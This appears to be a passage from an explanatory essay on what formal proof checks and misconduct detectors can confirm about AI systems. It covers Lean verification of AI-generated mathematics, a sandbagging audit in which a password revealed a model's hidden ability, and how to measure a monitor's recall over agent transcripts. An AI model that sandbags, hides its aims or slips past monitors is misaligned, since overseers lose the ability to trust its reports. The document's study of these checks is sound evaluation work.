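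Selection also affects what the release shows about the model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones the model couldn't solve. An earlier release in August contained ten results, all with Lean proofs, but Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Knowing about the failures would help readers judge how far to trust the model's next unchecked answer, though it wouldn't change whether a checked theorem is true.

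### Whether the formal statement is the one people meant

Lean checks the claim that someone wrote down, which may not be the claim they meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a function sorts lists, and formalises this as "the output is in ascending order". A function that always returns an empty list meets that condition, so Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Lean can't supply that condition, because nothing in the formal statement indicates it's missing.

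People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions. They also have to check that the proof doesn't add convenient assumptions or use "sorry", the Lean keyword that lets a writer skip a step. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

A theorem's written proof may be faulty even when the theorem is correct and has a valid Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared written proofs with the Lean versions that AI had produced from them. In the first two examples below, they asked ChatGPT to translate a written proof into Lean. The third comes from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

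| Claim | Written proof | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 | Wrong: factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² | Correct: uses (x − 1)²(x + 1) |
| For a symmetric matrix A, the diagonal entries of A² never have a negative sum | Correct: first changes the coordinates | Correct: doesn't change the coordinates |
| A bound on one function's derivatives up to order m | Uses another function's derivatives up to order m + 4 | Needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so proves less |

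At x = 0 the polynomial in the first row equals 1, but the wrong factorisation gives −1. ChatGPT fixed the mistake in the Lean version, which passed the computer check. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the written proof was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that this happens because the AI revises its Lean code until the computer accepts it, and the computer checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument is wrong, the AI has to find a different one to succeed. They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, because some ambiguities depend on problems harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This limit applies to a fully general translator, and people may still be able to settle what a particular statement means.

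They do not claim that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

A Lean check can therefore provide a gold label for whether a theorem is true, but not for whether an explanation is valid, which safety researchers often want to know about a model's written reasoning.

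### Safety questions that a machine can check

Yang and colleagues list several signals that replace a person's judgment of each case: the result of running a program, acceptance by a formal checker, the outcome of a game, and an observable change in the environment. They point out that these signals may still depend on rules or environments that people made.

Some safety questions have answers that can be checked. A proof can show that a program never reads memory outside the block reserved for it, and a working attack can show that another program does. Logs may show whether an AI agent deleted a file. In the auditing game for sandbagging, a password that raised a model's score confirmed that the model had an ability it normally didn't show.

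Nobody has an equivalent check for whether a model is honest or has a hidden aim. Before a computer could verify "this model does not deceive its users", people would have to define deception in terms of the model's calculations or behaviour. Any definition might leave something out, as the one in the sorting example did, so a model could satisfy it and still deceive people.

Formal proof could still help to test label-free elicitation. Researchers could record which unsettled mathematical statements an elicitation method labels "true", then score the method as Lean proofs and disproofs appear. The labels from Lean could be right even where every mathematician had guessed wrong. The test would cover only statements that someone settles, which may be the easier ones. It would also provide little evidence about whether the method works on a model's beliefs about its own aims, which the model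 may represent quite differently from mathematics.

### Confirming what a method flags

Where there is no general checker, people can still investigate individual flags. Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT they suspected that one lemma in the Navier–Stokes proof had been mistranslated into code, and asked it to point out any discrepancies. In under four minutes it reported the extra derivative in the last row of the table and cited the relevant lines of code. The researchers then compared the paper and the code by hand and found the same mismatch. They had given ChatGPT no labelled examples of mistranslation, although they had told it which lemma to check.

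Comparing the two texts doesn't require trusting ChatGPT, so the comparison is good evidence that the lead was right, but it doesn't show how many mismatches ChatGPT would miss. The researchers present a second confirmed example and warn that there may be more.

The Firefox bug reports that Carlini and colleagues describe have the same limitation. Their precision (the share of flags that are correct) was 100%, but their recall (the share of all real flaws that the model found) is unknown. A detector that correctly flags one obvious case and misses thousands of others still has perfect precision.

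Checking unflagged cases takes much more work than checking flagged ones. Suppose a detector scans 1,000,000 transcripts of an AI agent's work and flags 200. Investigators use server logs to confirm misconduct in 60 of them, so precision is 30%. They then check 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and find no misconduct.

If a share p of the unflagged transcripts contained misconduct, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.3%, so the investigators can say with 95% confidence that the detector missed no more than 0.3%. But 0.3% of nearly a million is some 3,000 transcripts. The detector may have caught everything, or it may have caught only 60 cases out of 3,060, which is 2%. A larger clean sample would raise this lower limit:

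| Unflagged transcripts checked, all clean | Most misses still plausible | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 58 | 51% |
| 350,000 | 6 | 91% |

Investigators would need more than 8,000 hours to review 50,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. They could save time by concentrating on transcripts that scored just below the detector's threshold. This would help them find misconduct that the detector narrowly missed, but they would overlook the worst misconduct if it scored no higher than normal transcripts.

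### When only positive results are followed up

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy or another definitive examination for patients who test positive, but rarely for those who test negative. If researchers calculate the test's accuracy from the examined patients alone, they leave out most of the cases the test missed.

Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive and a random tenth of those who test negative.

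| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill, examined | Healthy, examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 |
| Negative | 40 | 810 | 4 | 81 |

The test detects 60% of ill patients, but among the ill patients whom doctors examined, it appears to detect 60 out of 64, or 94%. The bias also makes the test look worse at clearing healthy people. Its false alarm rate is 10% among all healthy people but 53% among those whom doctors examined.

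Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. In this example, it amounts to counting each examined patient with a negative result ten times, which restores the true figures of 60% and 10%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, doctors are no more likely to examine those who are ill. It fails if doctors examine patients with negative results because of symptoms that nobody recorded. It also can't be used unless doctors examine some patients with negative results.

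A developer who investigates only flagged transcripts is in that last position. Random checks of unflagged transcripts solve the problem only if the reviewers can recognise misconduct. If no reviewer can find a particular flaw, the sample will always appear free of it, however many functions they read. The 0.3% limit in the earlier example applies only to misses that the reviewers would have noticed.

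### Flags that nobody can confirm

Sometimes people can't judge the flagged cases either. Suppose investigators confirm 60 of the 200 flagged transcripts, reject 100 and can't decide about 40. Precision is between 30% and 50% if the rejections are right. If the detector can recognise misconduct that the investigators can't, some of the rejected flags may be correct too, and precision could be from 30% to 100%.

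The developer might still adjust the detector so that investigators reject fewer of its flags. Measured precision would rise, but the detector would increasingly flag only what the investigators already recognise. The developer would be using their verdicts as labels, which would bring back the circularity that label-free training was meant to avoid.

Unconfirmed flags can still show people where to look. If a flag comes with a specific prediction, such as an input that should crash the program, people can test it without understanding how the detector made it. Without such a prediction, they have to decide what to do before they know whether the flag is right.

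OpenAI faced a similar choice in October 2026, when it said that its model had solved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in physics. According to Hindustan Times, the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Waiting does relatively little harm in that case, because physicists already use the theory without the proof. A developer who withholds a flagged model, however, loses the use of it and may never learn whether the warning was right.
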